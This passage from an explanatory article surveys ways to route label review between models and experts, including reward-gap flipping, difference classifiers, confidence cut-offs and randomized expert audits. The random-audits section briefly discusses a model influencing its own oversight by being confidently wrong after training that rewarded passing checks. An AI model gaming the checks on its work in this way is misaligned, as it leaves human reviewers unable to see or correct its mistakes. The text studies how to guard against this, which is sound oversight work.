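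Finding wrong labels is different from finding the labels that most improve a model. Bernhardt and colleagues compared their score with a standard active-learning score, which picks the items expected to be most useful for training. Classifiers trained on the two cleaned datasets were almost equally accurate, at 68.4% and 68.3%, but using the active-learning score led to far fewer corrected labels.

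*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) follows the other policy and lets a model change labels without review. GPT-4o first labels which response in each pair is better. A reward model, which gives each response a score, then trains on those labels. The reward gap for each pair is the score of the response GPT-4o preferred minus the score of the other. A negative gap is a dispute, since it means the reward model gave the higher score to the response GPT-4o rejected.

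They rank the pairs by this gap and find the point near the top where the gap starts to rise sharply. If that point is at +3, they treat gaps below −3 as equally strong evidence in the other direction and flip those labels automatically. Humans review pairs from −3 upward, where the gap is weaker evidence against the label. This closely matches the review rule. They then add the human labels to the training data for a new reward model and repeat the process.

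On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% after humans had labelled 6% of the data. On a dataset of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after humans had labelled 7%. Having humans label the same number of randomly chosen examples improved accuracy only marginally.

The human labels were essential, but so was the way the researchers used them. These are accuracies, in per cent, on the first dataset after five rounds that started from GPT-4o mini's labels and 75.0% accuracy:

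| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7 |
| Human labels, used like any others | 75.8 |
| Human labels repeated four times, with doubtful pairs left out of training | 87.7 |

Choosing the right labels to review achieved almost nothing until the corrections had enough weight in training.

The headline accuracies are hard to trust fully because a model helped determine the ground truth. Xu and colleagues thought that many of the original human labels were wrong, so they trained a reward model on them and flipped those that conflicted with its predictions, 25% in the first dataset and 20% in the second. The simulated human reviewers then gave these altered labels as their answers. This favors a method that uses a reward model to find errors, since another reward model was used to define them. Models trained on the altered data did improve, according to a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge,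 so the flipping may have corrected more labels than it corrupted. Still, a fairer test would use labels from people who had checked each pair. The comparison with weak-to-strong training is also loose, because the reward model had 8 billion parameters and was probably no more capable than GPT-4o.

### Learning where the supervisor goes wrong

Neither policy finds shared errors, because both rely on a model disagreeing with the label. An alternative is to compare some weak labels with an expert's and train a *difference classifier* to predict where the two will differ. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) gives the example of a medical resident who labels images cheaply and a physician who labels them reliably. The physician would label the images where the difference classifier predicts that the two will disagree, and the resident's labels would be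 used for the rest.

Zhang and Chaudhuri show that the plain version of this idea has a serious flaw. If the difference classifier misses some of the resident's mistakes, those wrong labels go into the training data, and collecting more data adds more of them. The final model may then never approach the best possible accuracy, a failure that statisticians call *inconsistency*. A false alarm only wastes one of the physician's labels. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore set a strict limit on missed differences and, within that limit, ask the physician for as few labels as possible.

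Their other change saves expert labels by training the difference classifier only where it is needed. In each round, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep every candidate model that could still be the best one, given the labels so far.
2. If all the candidates agree on a new item, use their answer without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree, consult the difference classifier, then ask either the physician or the resident.

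Each round halves the permitted gap to the best model's error rate and trains a new difference classifier on the items where the candidates still disagree. The number of expert labels this takes is roughly proportional to the share of items they disagree on. If that share is only a tenth, training the difference classifier takes about a tenth as many expert labels as it would over the whole dataset.

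Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that this version is consistent if a difference classifier with few enough misses exists. It saves expert labels when the weak labeller is often right about items near the boundary between the classes. If the weak labeller is mostly wrong there, the later rounds send almost every item to the expert, and the total number of expert labels is of the same order as when using the expert alone. They ran no experiments, and their results describe how the number of expert labels grows, with constants that could be large in practice.

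The method works best when the weak labeller is biased. It does less well when mistakes are random, because nothing about an item then predicts whether its label is wrong. Using a student's disagreement has the opposite strengths, since it catches random errors well but tends to miss systematic ones. A difference classifier could also learn to recognise errors the student shares with the weak labeller, if its training sample includes labels the student agrees with. In the tobacco-lawsuit documents, it could learn from an expert's checks that many pages labelled as letters are really memos. Trust functions, which predict whether a label is right from the supervisor's hidden states, apply much the same idea to AI supervisors.

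### Leaving confident labels unchecked

Skipping expert review of the labels a model is confident about saves the most work. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested whether this is safe. The study used Jev, a commercial *decision model*, which picks from a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each one instead of writing text. It ran Jev on 18 tasks, such as detecting irony or political ideology, and used three of them as a pilot.

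A minimum standard for routing was registered before the main analysis. On the median task, items with a confidence of at least 0.9 had to be at least 85% accurate and make up at least 15% of all items. The model met the size requirement, with 37.6% of items, but missed the accuracy requirement, with 81.5%. The uncertainty range for accuracy is 69% to 90%, so the true median could be above the target. At 81.5% accuracy, even the confident labels would be worth reviewing whenever a wrong label costs more than about 5.4 times as much as a review.

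Accuracy on confident items varied widely around the median. Six of the 14 tasks with any confident items met the accuracy target, including figurative language at 97.5% and Indian English dialect at 92.2%. At the low end, accuracy was 61.1% for predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic.

The worst result was on empathy in peer-support conversations. Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38.3% of those answers were right, against a base rate of 37.1% for the whole task. Accepting the confident labels without review would have left almost half of the dataset wrong. The confidence scores alone could not reveal the problem, because a task with many confident answers looks like an easy one. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that success on one task is little evidence of success on the next, and recommend checking confidence against a small set of correct labels for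 each concept being measured.

Ibrahim and Zaki also sent the items Jev was less confident about to a stronger language model instead of a person. With a confidence cut-off of 0.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the second model, the combination had a median accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, and cost 56% as much. Keeping Jev's mistakes did little harm because Gemini would have made many mistakes of its own, so a low standard for leaving labels unchecked was enough. The standard needs to be much higher when the checker is an expert who is nearly always right.

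A small sample of expert labels can also set the cut-off. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) uses model labels for low-uncertainty items and expert labels for the rest, so that the error rate of the finished dataset stays below a chosen limit with high probability. As *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) explains, the method uses the sample to calculate a cautious upper bound on the error rate, then picks a cut-off that keeps this bound within the limit. On the empathy task, such a sample would have exposed the problem, and most items would have gone to the expert.

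The error limit covers the whole dataset, including the items the expert labels. If the limit is 5% and an infallible expert labels half of the items, up to 10% of the model's labels can be wrong. The error rate could be even higher on hard items that the model is confident about.

### Random audits

A cut-off chosen once can go out of date as the items change. Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, deal with this by having an expert check a random part of every batch. Their task is to name the type of each cell on a pathology slide, where the mix of cells and their appearance change as the pathologist moves across the tissue. For each batch of about 500 cells, the method does the following:

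1. Make a list of plausible types for each cell, consisting of every type whose score reaches that type's threshold.
2. Choose 10% of the batch at random and ask the expert to label those cells, however confident the model is about them.
3. Among the other cells, accept the model's label if the list has at most one type on it. Set the rest aside for an expert to settle later, with the list as a guide.
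4. Count how often the true type was missing from the list in the random sample, and adjust the thresholds for the next batch.

The adjustment uses a running level for each type, which starts at the target error rate. Suppose the target is 10% and the random sample contains 20 cells of one type. The target allows for two misses, but the expert finds five. With a step size of 0.005, the level changes by

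0.005 × (2 − 5) = −0.015

and drops from 0.10 to 0.085. The new threshold is then the score that 8.5% of recently checked cells of that type fall below, rather than 10%. This is a lower threshold, so the lists get longer, and the model's labels go through without review less often. If there are fewer misses than expected, the threshold rises and the lists get shorter.

The method can accept a wrong label automatically only if the true type was missing from the list (when the list is empty, the method uses the top-scoring type), so the rate of these misses limits the rate of wrong automatic labels. Because the expert's sample is random, it gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate in the whole batch, including the cells that nobody checks. The researchers prove that the long-run error rate among the cells outside the random sample stays at or below the target for every cell type, however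 the data change. They assume that each type keeps appearing, but not that the model's confidence is informative; if the model is poor, the method accepts fewer of its labels.

In tests on pancreas, lung and ovary slides, the miss rates moved towards the 10% target in most settings, but more slowly for rare cell types. Up to 70% of cells did not need an expert's check. The model was unreliable on endocrine cells in the pancreas, and the method accepted almost none of its labels for those cells. Random samples of 1% also worked, but the thresholds took longer to settle. When the researchers instead set the thresholds once, using ten random batches, the final error rates varied widely from run to run.

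The guarantee limits wrong automatic labels as a share of all cells outside the random sample, including those set aside for later, so the error rate among accepted labels can exceed the target. With 1,000 cells, 100 in the random sample and 700 accepted automatically, a 10% target allows 90 errors, or 13% of the accepted labels. If the method accepts only 200, 90 errors would be 45% of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe another method, Conformal Labeling, that controls the error rate among accepted labels but needs a labelled sample that resembles the new items. Their own guarantee also holds only in the long run, and most of their tests used existing labels instead of a working pathologist.

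Random review also answers a more general objection to routing by confidence, that it lets a model influence its own oversight. If the expert checks only low-confidence cases, the model's confident mistakes go unchecked, whether the confidence comes from poor calibration, from copying the supervisor or from training that rewarded the model for passing checks. When the expert's corrections become training data for the next model, they won't cover these mistakes, so the next model may repeat them. The record of past reviews will also look reassuring because it contains few of them.

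A model's reports can't affect which labels land in a random sample, as long as someone draws the sample after the model's answers are final. If an expert checks a random 5% of the accepted labels and 100 of the accepted labels are wrong, the chance of missing every error is 0.6%. If only ten are wrong, it is 60%. Random checks therefore reveal common failures but often miss rare ones. They also correct very few errors directly, so their main use is to show when a routing rule has stopped working.

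The expert should also judge each item without seeing the model's answer, as the experts did in Nahum and colleagues' audit. In Zhang and colleagues' demonstration interface, each cell in the random sample is already filled in with the model's preferred label, and the expert changes it if it is wrong. That is faster, but a tired expert may let a plausible mistake stand, and the audit would then underestimate the error rate.

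### A procedure

These pieces fit together into a procedure for a fixed budget:

1. **Sort the disputes.** Get the student's answer and confidence for each item from a training run that left the item out. Group the disputes by confidence and by a difficulty rating that comes from neither model.
2. **Run a pilot.** Have the expert check a random sample from each group, and a random sample of the labels that the student and supervisor agree on.
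3. **Estimate q for each group.** Use the share of checked disputes in which the student was right, and allow for the uncertainty of a small sample.
4. **Route the rest.** Send the groups with the highest min(q, 1 − q) to the expert first. Stop when the budget runs out or a review no longer pays. For the remaining disputes, use the student's answer where q is clearly above one half, and otherwise keep the weak label.
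5. **Keep auditing.** In every new batch, check some agreements and some automatically settled disputes at random. Repeat the pilot if the student, the supervisor or the type of item changes.

In the budget example, the 1,800 disputes might divide like this:

| Group | Disputes | True q | Reviews, including the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, easy | 800 | 97% | 50 |
| Confident, hard | 200 | 55% | 200 |
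| Unsure, easy | 400 | 80% | 150 |
| Unsure, hard | 400 | 49% | 400 |

The pilot uses 50 checks on each group, and another 200 go to agreements, which leaves 600 for routing. Grouping by confidence alone would have hidden the second row, because the student is right in 89% of all its confident disputes. With 50 checks, the estimate of q for that row could be off by 14 percentage points, but it is accurate enough to show that these disputes need an expert.

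This plan leaves about 658 errors, compared with 691 when the expert starts with the unsure disputes and ignores difficulty. Using the 200 agreement checks on more disputes would have left about 633, so the audit leaves about 25 more errors. However, the expert finds about 15 wrong labels among the 200 agreements, which suggests that between 400 and 1,000 of the 8,200 agreements are wrong. That range is wide, but checking only disputes would give no estimate of the errors among agreements.

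How to handle those errors depends on what the 15 have in common. If most of them are mix-ups between the same two categories, the expert can clarify the labelling instructions or label more such items to train a difference classifier. If they seem unrelated, the options are to check more agreements at random or add another model that makes different mistakes.
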